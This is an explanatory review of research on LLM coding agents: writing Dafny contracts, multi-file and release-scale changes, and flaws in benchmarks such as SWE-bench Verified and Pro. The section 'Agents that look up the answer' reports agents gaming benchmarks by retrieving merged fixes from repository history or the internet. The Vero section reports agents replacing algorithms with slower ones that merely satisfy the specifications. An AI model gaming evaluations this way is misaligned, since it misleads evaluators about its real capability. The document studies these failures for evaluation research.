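A postcondition can be too weak for the next method to use, or too strong for its own method to satisfy. If no input can satisfy a method's precondition, the verifier will accept almost any code in that method, but no other code can call it.

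In the shop, the programmers could put the cache invariant in both the precondition and the postcondition of `set_price`. The verifier would then reject the function without running it, because the database could contain 12 while the cache still contained 10. To clear the cache, `set_price` would also need to list it in the `modifies` clause.

### Can models write these contracts?

In *Local Success Does Not Compose* (ICLR 2026), Xu, Li and colleagues tested this with DafnyCOMP, a benchmark of 400 programs, each with two to five interacting functions. In 300 of them, the functions form a chain in which each passes its result to the next. The other 100 have more varied structures. Each model receives the code without its contracts and has to write all five kinds of clause where needed. It succeeds if Dafny can then verify the whole program.

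On the chains, the best model succeeded on only 2% of the programs within eight attempts, and most models succeeded on less than 1%. On earlier benchmarks of single functions, models had verified more than 58%.

The 2025 preprint of the study included only the 300 chains and reported a higher top score. Again given up to eight attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote valid Dafny syntax for 99% of the programs, but Dafny could verify its contracts for only 7%. The conference version replaces that 7% with 2%. The preprint gives an average of 3.69% for its 13 models, but the scores in its table average about 1.3%. Both versions predate the leading models of December 2026.

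The preprint sorts 900 failures into types:

- In 39%, a contract was incomplete, too weak or too strong, so a proof failed elsewhere. For example, a function that adds up the digits of a number never returns a negative result. If its contract leaves this out and the next function requires a non-negative number, the proof fails even though the program works.
- In 22%, the code and its annotations contradicted each other. One model included the statement that 0 is at least 1.
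- In 14%, the reasoning broke down over repeated steps. Some loops had conditions that the code didn't preserve, and some functions had no valid argument that they would stop.
- The other 25% included syntax errors and proofs that ran out of time.

Only the 39% are clearly failures of composition, since the other kinds can occur inside a single function. The comparison with single-function benchmarks doesn't isolate composition either. DafnyBench, one of those benchmarks, removes the annotations inside functions, whereas DafnyCOMP removes the contracts, and DafnyCOMP's programs also need about 3.5 times as many loop conditions. Composition is therefore only part of the reason for the fall from 58% to 2%.

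Xu and colleagues suggested in the preprint that the cause is a basic limitation of how current models are built, but the way they made the benchmark is evidence against this. Claude Sonnet 4 translated programs from Python into Dafny one fragment at a time, with up to ten rounds of corrections based on the verifier's errors. It produced verified versions of 564 out of 1,200 programs, and the team chose the benchmark's 300 from these. The model had therefore already written working contracts for every program in the test, yet without the verifier's help it succeeded on only 3.3% of them in eight attempts. The comparison isn't exact, because the model could also choose how to write the code during translation, but feedback and smaller steps clearly made a large difference.

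Extra support also helps with single functions. *DafnyPro* (2026) describes a system that guides a model as it writes annotations. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet verified 86% of DafnyBench, 16 percentage points above the best previous result for that model.

### Newer agents with fixed specifications

Newer agents do much better when they are given the specifications. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write the code and proofs for 43 repositories in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The agents could run the checker and had 90 minutes per repository. GPT-5.5, at a very high reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications and fully completed 27 repositories. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8 and was often still writing proofs when time ran out.

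GPT-5.5 proved every specification in 63% of the repositories, which have about 63 specifications each on average. If its failures were independent, it would have roughly a 1 in 5,000 chance of completing a repository of that size. The failures were instead concentrated in the remaining repositories, where the unproved specifications typically depended on the same few invariants, which the agent never found.

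Referring to another module made a specification only slightly harder to prove. Agents failed most often on statements that an output accounts for every relevant input, with a failure rate of 47% across all the agents. This suggests that, once the interface is fixed, finding the conditions that hold across the whole program is harder for agents than crossing a file boundary.

Even a complete set of proofs covers only what the specifications include. In five cases, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met every specification but was less efficient. Developers who need fast code therefore have to include speed in the specifications or measure it separately.

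### Does it help to write the parts separately?

A language model works from its context, the text it has received and written so far. *Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Rothberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that two subtasks in one context interfere with each other, so it can be better to solve them in separate contexts.

They measure difficulty by the average number of attempts needed for one correct solution, written N, which is 1 divided by the chance of success. If a model solves task A half the time and task B a quarter of the time, then N is 2 for A and 4 for B. Writing them separately and testing only the combination takes 2 × 4 = 8 attempts on average. The theorem gives a minimum for writing both in one context:

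N(A and B) ≥ N(A) × N(B) × e^(Δ(L₁ + L₂)/4)

L₁ and L₂ are the lengths in tokens of the shortest solutions, and Δ is a positive number that depends on the strength of the interference. The penalty for sharing a context therefore grows exponentially with the length of the code.

Correct parts fail when they are combined because random interference does more harm than good. A model chooses each token using probabilities computed from scores. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.9. Shifting the scores by two units against it lowers this to about 0.55, but an equal shift in its favour raises it only to about 0.985. If one token gets the bad shift and the next gets the good one, the chance that both are correct falls from 0.81 to 0.54, and such losses multiply over hundreds of tokens.

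The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The other subtask adds noise to the scores that is limited in size and, on a weighted average, as likely to help the correct token as to hurt it.
- The model is never almost certain that the next token is right, or almost certain that it is wrong.
- The solutions are long enough, at least about 200 tokens by the team's estimate, and there aren't too many different correct ones.

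The first of these implies that solving one subtask doesn't help with the other. Even then, the result holds only with high probability.

Wolf and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B, a small model, to solve two unrelated problems in one program. Most pairs of HumanEval problems took about twice as many attempts as solving the problems separately, and some took ten times as many. Most pairs of harder contest problems took at least five times as many. The larger Llama 3 70B did much better on the same contest pairs but struggled with combinations of four problems.

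These results support the direction of the effect but not the size the formula implies. With the team's estimate of 0.2 for Δ, 400 tokens of code would multiply the number of attempts by almost 500 million, but the largest measured factor was about 20. One likely reason is that models are nearly certain about many tokens in code, which breaks the second assumption.

The parts of a real program also differ from unrelated problems because each may contain information that the others need. In PolyCodeEval, functions passed more often when the model wrote them as part of a whole file than when it wrote them alone. Writing each part in a separate context removes distractions, but it can also remove useful information from the other parts. Wolf and colleagues leave the problem of keeping separate agents consistent to future work.

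In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same repository. The agents worked in separate copies and could send each other messages. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both features worked in about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the success rate of one agent that wrote both. Messaging made the agents less likely to edit the same lines in conflicting ways, but didn't significantly raise their success rate.

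In one failed task, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. In other tasks, one agent relied on an old version of an interface that the other was changing. In others, the agents agreed on an order of operations, but the merged code didn't preserve it.

Wolf's test problems were unrelated, while CooperBench's features were designed to overlap, which probably explains much of the difference between their results. Splitting up a program is most likely to work when a contract already specifies what the parts must pass to each other, though neither study tested this.

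## Do coding agents still fail on changes that span many files?

Coding agents still fail on changes that span many files, but much less often than in 2025. On SWE-bench Pro, where the developers' fixes change about four files on average, the best reported score rose from 23% in September 2025 to 80% in June 2026. Agents still have trouble with tasks that combine many requirements, such as a whole software release, and they often miss details in large programs. The number of files is a poor guide to which tasks they will fail, because a change to many files is usually also longer and more scattered.

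### SWE-bench Pro scores over time

Fixes in SWE-bench Pro average 107 lines in 4.1 files, compared with 14 lines in 1.2 files for SWE-bench Verified. When Deng and colleagues launched Pro, GPT-5 solved 23.3% of its public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 23.1%, while most leading models already solved over 70% of Verified. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 solved 80% of Pro and 95% of Verified, according to Anthropic's system card.

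| Model | Reported by | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Deng and colleagues, September 2025 | – | 23.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | Deng and colleagues, leaderboard in October 2026 | – | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Deng and colleagues, leaderboard in October 2026 | – | 46.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Anthropic, June 2026 | 80.6% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4, very high reasoning | Deng and colleagues, leaderboard in October 2026 | – | 59.1% |
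| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, June 2026 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, June 2026 | 95.0% | 80.0% |

Better models explain only part of the rise from 23% to 80%. The two GPT-5 scores differ by 18.5 points, about a third of that rise. Deng and colleagues ran some leaderboard models with a cost cap and a limit of 50 turns, and the others with no cap and up to 250 turns. The higher GPT-5 score also comes from a high reasoning setting.

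Gemini 3.1 Pro's two scores differ by eight points. Deng and colleagues measured the lower one with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness. Anthropic took its rivals' scores from their developers' reports or public leaderboards, but ran its own models at maximum reasoning effort and averaged five trials.

The gap between scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro has narrowed from about 50 points for the leading models of September 2025 to 15 points for Fable 5. But Fable 5 still fails four times as often on Pro's larger tasks (20%) as on Verified's (5%). The size of the changes may not be the only reason, since Pro also covers more programming languages and models are less likely to have seen its solutions in training.

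Anthropic released a stronger model, Fable 5.2, in November 2026. The benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists newer coding tests instead of SWE-bench Pro.

### Results by number of files

An average of four files per task can hide a large difference between tasks that change one file and tasks that change ten. *MobileDev-Bench* (Fakorede, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) groups its results by the number of files changed. The researchers collected 407 issues from 19 mobile apps, mostly for Android, and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder. The table gives the lowest and highest resolve rates among the four models.

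| Files in the developers' fix | Tasks | Model has to find the files | Model is told which files to edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 12.7–15.5% | 9.9–25.4% |
| 2–3 | 89 | 2.2–4.5% | 0–3.4% |
| 4–5 | 52 | 0–3.8% | 0–3.8% |
| 6–10 | 70 | 0% | 0–3.0% |
| 11 or more | 125 | 0% | 0% |

Fakorede and colleagues ran the models through Agentless, a fixed procedure, rather than as agents. The model lists the files and functions that probably need changes and writes several patches, and the procedure picks one. The model has no terminal, so it can't see a build fail and try again. The team also turned extended reasoning off or set it low when the models had to find the files themselves. Even single-file tasks failed about 85% of the time, so these results are weak evidence of what a modern agent can do.

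Newer agents do far better on other tasks in Kotlin, the main language of Android apps. On the Kotlin Benchmark, updated in November 2026, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 solved 75.3% of tasks. We can't tell from this score how the agent would do on the MobileDev-Bench fixes that change ten files.

Finding the right files was one obstacle in MobileDev-Bench. On single-file tasks, the models edited the correct file 35–55% of the time. When the fix involved 11 or more files, they edited only 2–3% of those files. Telling the models which files to edit raised the number of solved tasks from 17 to 23 for Claude and from 13 to 18 for GPT-5.2. The other two models got worse, partly because they made unnecessary changes to the files they were given.

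The models did just as badly on long fixes as on fixes that span many files. They solved 14–16% of tasks whose fix was at most ten lines long, and almost none whose fix was over 50 lines. The median fix was seven lines for solved tasks and 106 for unsolved ones. Fakorede and colleagues didn't compare fixes of the same length that span different numbers of files, so their results can't separate the effect of length from the effect of file count.

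Models may also fail more often on large fixes because these probably introduce more new names, and a model has no way to guess a name that the developers invented in the fix if a test uses it. In 348 of the 407 tasks, at least one test didn't exist or couldn't run before the fix, often because the project wouldn't compile with it. This can happen when a test uses an invented name. Two annotators reviewed every task for clear issues and suitable tests, which should have removed some such cases.

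### What predicts failure across 45,769 tasks

Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, compared many properties of tasks at once. They used 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories, most of them Python projects, with about five recorded attempts at each task. The open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B made all the attempts in the OpenHands harness, with up to 100 steps per attempt. It solved half of the tasks on every attempt, a third on none, and the remaining 18% on only some.

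Al-Haque and Johnson described each task with 54 measurements. Thirteen cover the developers' patch, such as the number of lines it deletes. Fourteen cover the repository, such as its size and how deeply its folders are nested. The other 27 cover the wording of the request, including its length and the number of pronouns per sentence. The researchers trained several statistical models on 80% of the tasks to predict whether any attempt would succeed, and tested them on the remaining 9,154.

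They report the accuracy of these predictions as an AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the statistical model gives a randomly chosen solved task a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen unsolved one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1.

| Measurements used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Wording of the request | 0.599 |
| Repository | 0.839 |
| Developers' patch | 0.846 |
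| Patch and repository | 0.861 |
| All 54 | 0.863 |

The best model therefore ranks about 86 out of 100 such pairs correctly, and adding the wording of the request to the other measurements barely improves its ranking.

The three strongest predictors of failure were the number of deleted lines, the number of separate edit blocks, and the average distance between edit blocks. Ten replaced lines count as one block if they are consecutive, but as ten if each is in a different place. The fourth strongest predictor was the number of top-level folders in the repository. The task with the lowest predicted chance of success, 1.3%, needed only a moderately large patch, but its repository had many top-level folders.

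Al-Haque and Johnson removed the total number of changed files from this ranking because it overlapped too closely with the other measurements. They kept the number of changed source files, which ranked below the top four. This suggests that scattered edits matter more than the file count, but the evidence isn't strong, because a ranking like this can't cleanly separate the importance of measurements that rise and fall together.

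The repository result probably looks stronger than it is. The study split its data by task, and the average repository supplied about 29 tasks, so many repositories must appear in both the training and the test data. File count, total size and folder depth can together identify a repository, so the statistical model may have learned which repositories Qwen3-Coder did badly on, as well as anything general about size. Testing the model on repositories left out of its training data would show how much of the 0.839 remains.

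The weak result for wording is based on measurements of grammar and length, which can't detect that a request leaves out an important requirement. The vague comment "work out the charge for a loan" would look clear by these measures. Wording mattered more in tasks where the other measurements suggested an average chance of success. At least one wording measurement was among the five strongest influences on the prediction in 70% of those tasks, compared with 7% of the hardest tasks.

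### Whole releases and long features

Many real projects involve larger changes than a single issue requires. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to turn one release of a Python project into the next. The agent gets the old code, the release notes, and the text of any issues and pull requests that the notes link to. The benchmark has 48 of these tasks from seven projects. The developers changed an average of 611 lines in 21 files per task, and the agent's version has to pass about 870 tests.

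GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 22.9% of SWE-EVO, using SWE-agent. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the study, solved 25% of SWE-EVO. SWE-EVO has few tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 15% to 39%.

We would expect scores to fall sharply even if each change were no harder than a Verified task. If GPT-5.2 has a 72.8% chance of getting each change right, and its errors are independent, it has about a 20% chance of getting five out of five right. The releases that no agent completed contained about 15 pull requests on average, while the easiest ones had fewer than two. The low scores show that agents rarely finish a whole release without error, but we can't conclude from them that combining changes makes each one harder.

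The study's results table also lists a higher score, 39.6% for GLM-4.7 in SWE-agent, but there is good reason to doubt it. The same model scored 4.2% in OpenHands. A score of 39.6% means 19 solved tasks, yet Le and colleagues report that about 64% of the tasks were not solved by any combination of model and harness, which leaves only about 17 that were. Their summary gives 25% as the best result.

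DeepSWE has more tasks and newer scores. People wrote its problems and tests for the benchmark, so the solutions don't come from earlier fixes. One task is to add a step size to list and string indexing in ABS, a small programming language. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* (2026), the solutions need roughly 600 lines, about 5.5 times as many as those in SWE-bench Pro. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 5%.

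GPT-5.5 did better on DeepSWE than on SWE-bench Pro, even though DeepSWE's solutions are much longer. Its SWE-bench Pro score in Anthropic's table is 58.6%. Opus 4.8 did worse on DeepSWE than on Pro. The harnesses and reasoning settings may differ, so neither comparison is strong evidence. Still, agents can clearly now solve some tasks that need 600 lines of code.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026), a Microsoft study, allows a fairer comparison because it ran the same 18 models in the same harness, GitHub Copilot CLI, on both Verified and DeepSWE. The study mainly examined successful patches, but its counts imply that the models solved, on average, about 46% of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, assuming each model attempted all of them, and about 77% of Verified. The best model reached 89.4% on Verified.

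Successful patches for DeepSWE contain about six times as many separate edits as those for Verified. If every edit carried the same independent risk of error, a sixfold increase would cut a 77% success rate to about 20%, but the actual rate is about 46%. This calculation is rough, because the patches include tests and documentation and the count leaves out failed attempts. Still, it suggests that these agents catch some of their mistakes, or that extra edits within one feature are less risky than separate fixes.

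### Rebuilding a program from scratch

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can rebuild 200 finished programs from scratch, ranging from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg. The agent can run the original program and read its documentation, but it can't see the code or use the internet. It can choose any programming language and file structure. The median original has 8,635 lines in 50 files. Hidden tests, a median of 770 per program, check whether the copy behaves like the original.

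In May 2026, none of nine models produced a copy of a program that passed every test. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Some models made few calls at their default settings. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 per program, compared with 475 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Less than a week after the paper came out, GPT-5.5 solved the first task at higher reasoning settings (Lieret, 2026).

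Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, passed 84–93% of the hidden tests across runs of one to five sessions. Opus 4.8 passed 79–88%. These are percentages of tests, not programs, so we can't tell from them how many copies passed every test.

Anthropic also left out 34 of the 200 programs because the original program passed fewer than 90% of the tests when Anthropic ran them. On those programs, even an exact copy would count as a failure. Yang and colleagues had discarded tests that the original didn't pass reliably, so the failures may come from differences between their test environment and Anthropic's. Whatever the cause, a strict score on ProgramBench understates what agents can do.

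ProgramBench measures size and completeness more than coordination between files, because models tended to put everything in a single file with long functions, whereas the human developers had spread the same program over dozens of files. A single-file program can still have interface errors and broken invariants, but the agent doesn't have to search for them across someone else's files.

### Does the number of files cause failure?

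The number of files in a patch measures how widely the edits are spread, not how much the agent has to understand. Renaming `days_late` in the library program changes every file that calls the function, but a text search finds the places and each edit is the same. The earlier fix that broke the reminders changed code in only one file, but it is harder to get right.

Stripe, the payments company, told Anthropic that Fable 5 completed a migration across a 50-million-line codebase in a day, and that the work would have taken a team over two months by hand. Migrations often repeat a similar edit in many places, so this may be closer to the renaming example than to building a new feature. Anthropic doesn't say how many files changed or how many errors remained, so the claim is hard to assess.

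Claude Sonnet 4.5 allows a more direct comparison because it was tested on two benchmarks with similar file counts. It solved 43.6% of SWE-bench Pro on the leaderboard, where fixes average 4.1 files, but only two of the 52 MobileDev-Bench tasks with four or five files, or 3.8%. Some Pro tasks involve fewer files than the average, and the apps and tests differ. Still, a more than tenfold gap is hard to explain if the number of files is what makes a task difficult. On Pro, the model worked as an agent and could run code, which probably helped a lot.

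The quality of the request may explain more of it. For SWE-bench Pro, experts rewrote each issue as a clear problem statement with a list of requirements, and sometimes named the interfaces that the tests use. MobileDev-Bench gives the model the original issue. The median issue is 173 tokens long, and the median fix is 93 lines. But in Le and colleagues' study, removing the linked issues and pull requests lowered scores only modestly. Longer requests also contain more requirements that a model can misread. A model that classified the failures attributed over 60% of GPT-5's to not following the instructions, although nobody checked its labels against human judgement.

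File count could still have some effect of its own. On tasks that required editing 11 or more files, Fakorede and colleagues told the models exactly which files to edit, but the models changed only 8–35% of them. These models couldn't build the project and run its tests, which can help an agent notice what it has missed.

None of these studies varied the number of files while keeping the task's length and clarity the same. On the current evidence, the file count is a less likely cause of failure than the length of a change, how scattered it is and how many requirements it combines.

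### Where the newest agents still fail

Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 in November 2026, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%, according to Anthropic. Fable 5.1 scored 32.4%, so scores are still rising quickly. The first version of FrontierCode used tasks from real pull requests and judged each patch against the project maintainers' criteria as well as tests. Some of the failures on 2.0 may therefore be working code that a maintainer would reject.

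Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2. The original FrontierSWE had 17 problems, such as building a PostgreSQL-compatible database server, and agents had 20 hours for each. The problems were too large to grade as simply right or wrong, so the benchmark measured how much of the job the agent completed or how fast the result ran. If the second version is scored the same way, 69.9% isn't the share of problems the model solved.

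Coding agents' clearest remaining weakness is finishing the details. SlopCodeBench, from Snorkel AI, grades agents' code at 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. GPT-6 Astra, at a very high reasoning setting, met the core requirements at 69% of the checkpoints but the strictest standard at only 16%. For Opus 5.5, the figures were 74% and 14%.

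## Does passing the tests mean a change is right for the whole codebase?

Passing the tests often doesn't mean a change is right for the whole codebase. Maintainers who reviewed AI patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests would have rejected roughly half of them, even after an adjustment for how often they reject good human patches. A benchmark score can also be too high because the model had been trained on the fix or looked it up, or too low because the tests reject correct code.

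### What the tests leave out

A test covers only behaviour that somebody thought to check, so the fix to `days_late` in the library program could pass its tests and still break the reminders.

Goel and colleagues measured how much SWE-bench Verified's tests miss by planting bugs. They took successful agent patches for 271 tasks and made 1,962 small changes to the patched code. The benchmark's tests missed 23% of these changes. Planted changes are sometimes harmless, so the tests' real miss rate is probably lower. But all of the changes were in code that the patch had edited, which the tests are most likely to run. The experiment didn't measure damage in other files, such as the reminders.

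Agents usually write their own tests, and these are worth keeping. The agents' tests caught 68% of the planted bugs, including 102 that the benchmark's tests had missed.

### Would maintainers merge the patches?

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is the most direct evidence. Four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Five models wrote the patches, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know who had written each patch and decided whether to accept it or ask for changes, as they would in their normal work.

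The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR attributes the shortfall to noise in the review process and divides every model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted rate is 50%.

Before this adjustment, the share of tasks with an acceptable patch was a third to a half of the share that passed the tests, and the gap averaged 35 percentage points. The adjustment reduces the gap to 24 points, still far larger than chance would produce.

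The human baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate could easily be 55% or 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers also rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so many of the rejections must have been over small matters. Some of these rejections probably reflect taste, and some may reflect standards that have changed since the original merge.

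The comparison is also uneven. The human patches had already been through review, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. A maintainer might have recognised an old patch. On the other hand, METR removed the agents' leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches.

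Some patches were rejected because they didn't solve the issue, others because they broke other code or had poor style. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but they failed the tests less often, and more of the rejected ones had only quality problems. All five models are at least a year old, so the study doesn't show how today's models would do.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, had bleaker results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged as it stood. But only four of them had passed the tests, and METR had no human patches for comparison. Those four needed an estimated average of 26 more minutes of work, on tasks that typically took a maintainer over an hour. All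 four lacked adequate tests, which would not have counted against them in the 2026 study, and one didn't work properly.

### Edits that the task didn't need

Reviewers often complain that agents change too much. Goel and colleagues tested this on 6,728 successful SWE-bench Verified patches from 18 models. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time, and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

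The typical agent patch changed 2.3 times as many lines as the developers' patch, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. In the average agent patch, 11% of the blocks of actual code were unneeded, compared with 14% in the average developer patch. Larger patches had a higher share of unneeded blocks, so the figures rise to about a quarter for agents and a third for developers when all the blocks are pooled instead of averaged over patches.

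So by this measure, agents don't over-edit more than people do. A stricter check reverses the result and puts the agents 4.5 points behind. It also counts a block as needed if undoing it changes the program's behaviour in the same way as the developers' patch does. This check favours the developers because their patch sets the standard.

"Unneeded" here means only that the tests don't require the code. The team compared the program with and without each unneeded block on extra inputs, and 89% of the blocks changed what it did. For instance, some made it raise an error on an unusual input or hide an error. The program passes the benchmark either way, so a passing score doesn't show whether these changes are right, and a reviewer still has to check them.

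Automatically removing unneeded code from a patch is risky because tests may not check everything the patch needs to do. Goel and colleagues deleted every block that neither the agent's own tests nor the project's older tests required. This removed two thirds of the unneeded code, but 11% of the trimmed patches then failed the benchmark's tests. Most of the code deleted by mistake did something that neither set of tests checked.

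On DeepSWE, the benchmark of longer features, agents and developers left about the same share of unneeded code, a fifth of the average patch. The models that solved more DeepSWE tasks also left more unneeded code.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

Scores can also be too low. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, partly because of an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

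- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the issue never mentions. One pull request had fixed three separate problems in the mathematics library SymPy. The task describes one of them and tests all three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

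These percentages apply to tasks that o3 found hard, not to the whole benchmark. They amount to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500.

Given that number, the newest scores are surprisingly high. Claude Fable 5 scored 95%, which means it failed only 25 tasks and must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. It may have memorized the fixes or guessed the missing details from the project's conventions, or the reviewers may have been too pessimistic about some tasks.

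OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks and AI agents investigated them. A researcher then made the final judgement and counted 200 as broken. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249.

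Some of these flaws raise scores instead of lowering them. For 9.4% of the tasks in the benchmark, the main problem the engineers most often chose was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass. In the agents' review, the figure was 4.1%. Both figures could be too low, because the filter was based partly on failed attempts, and tests that are too lenient produce few of those.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set. The audit found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because the issue was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. This is roughly consistent with OpenAI's estimate, which also counts tasks whose tests are too lenient.

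### Fixes that the model has already seen

OpenAI's other reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was contamination. It used GPT-5 to question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, looking for signs that the task had been in their training data. It found such signs in all three models for some tasks. Given part of one sentence from an issue in the web framework Django, GPT-5.2 named the method that the developers had changed and wrote out the new condition. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word from another project's fix. These examples show that contamination exists, but not how much it raises scores.

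In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that by removing tasks whose fixes a model had probably seen. Their two-stage filter needs only the model's written answers and the project's public history, so it also works on models whose training data is secret.

1. **Did the model train on this project?** The program finds snippets that recur in the project and contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the text before it. It gives the model that text and checks whether the model produces the word. Suppose a model would succeed 10% of the time on a project it had never seen. The chance of six or more successes in 20 attempts would then be about 1%, so six successes would be good evidence that it had seen the project.
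2. **Was the fix still there when training data collection ended?** The program compares each part of the developers' patch with the project's code on that date. If every part has a close match, it removes the task. If the comparison is unclear, it puts the later code into the faulty version and runs the tests. If they pass, it removes the task too.

The team checked the filter on three open models whose training data is public. On SWE-bench Verified, it caught about 98% of the contaminated tasks and wrongly removed about 10% of the clean ones.

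The first stage, applied to leaderboard entries from October 2025, found that every closed model had trained on every project in the benchmark. The second stage therefore determined which tasks were removed, leaving 174 of the 500 tasks for most models. The ten best entries then scored 5–12% lower relative to their original scores. On tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours, their scores fell by 20–29%.

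The overall drop overstates the effect because the remaining tasks are harder on average. Tasks that take one to four hours make up 8% of the full benchmark but 14% of the remaining tasks. The "same mix" column below corrects for this by giving each difficulty level the same weight as in the original 500 tasks.

| Leaderboard entry | All 500 tasks | After filtering | After filtering, same mix | One- to four-hour tasks, before and after |
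|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% | 19 of 42; 9 of 25 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% | 14 of 42; 5 of 21 |
| OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.4% | 62.1% | 65.1% | 14 of 42; 6 of 25 |

Most of the drop disappears for the top entry. The drops on longer tasks are based on very few cases. Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands solved six of the 25 remaining tasks, two fewer than it needed to match its original rate.

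The drop doesn't establish memorisation, because the filter identifies fixes that a model could have seen, whether or not it remembered them. Most of the benchmark's fixes predate the models' training, so the tasks left after filtering are mainly ones where developers later rewrote or removed the fix. Code that needs rewriting may be harder to repair, which could also explain the drop.

Older models' scores fell much more. On Verified, the relative drop was 42.5% for a 2023 model and 5.2% for one from 2025. The drop was also larger on the Java tasks of another benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench, where one entry lost over half its score. However, the ten best entries there used older models than those on Verified, and only 58 to 71 tasks remained after filtering.

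Sometimes the issue contains the answer. Wu and colleagues looked at 61 tasks that all ten top Verified entries solved even though the filter found no sign of the fix in training. In 21 of them, the issue suggested a solution. One proposed raising a particular error, and the developers' patch raised it. Using such a hint isn't cheating, since a developer would use it too, but it leaves the model with less of the work that the score seems to measure.

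Having a fix in its training data doesn't guarantee that a model will succeed either. All ten entries failed 30 tasks whose fixes were probably in their training data, and in 16 of these tasks the most common problem was finding the right place to edit.

### Agents that look up the answer

An agent with internet access can find the merged pull request online, so it doesn't need to have memorized the fix. The project's stored history can also contain later commits, including the one that fixed the bug.

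Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* examines whether models pass coding benchmarks by looking up the fix. Jain did the study for Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own models. An AI auditor read all 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-bench Pro and concluded that in 63% of the successful ones, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor deleted the project history and blocked nearly all internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

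The problem looks smaller in the scores than the 63% figure suggests. That figure corresponds to about 400 successes, but Opus 4.8 lost only about 100 without internet access. It could apparently have solved around three quarters of those 400 tasks without looking anything up. Blocking the internet also cuts off ordinary documentation, so some of the lost successes may have been legitimate.

It is hard to know how much this affects other teams' scores. Anthropic reported 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on Pro, closer to Cursor's sealed result than to its open one. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from their task environments. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

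### Benchmarks that grade the whole change

Two newer benchmarks try to measure both whether a patch works and whether it belongs in the codebase. Both come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode. Snorkel AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, built Senior SWE-Bench.

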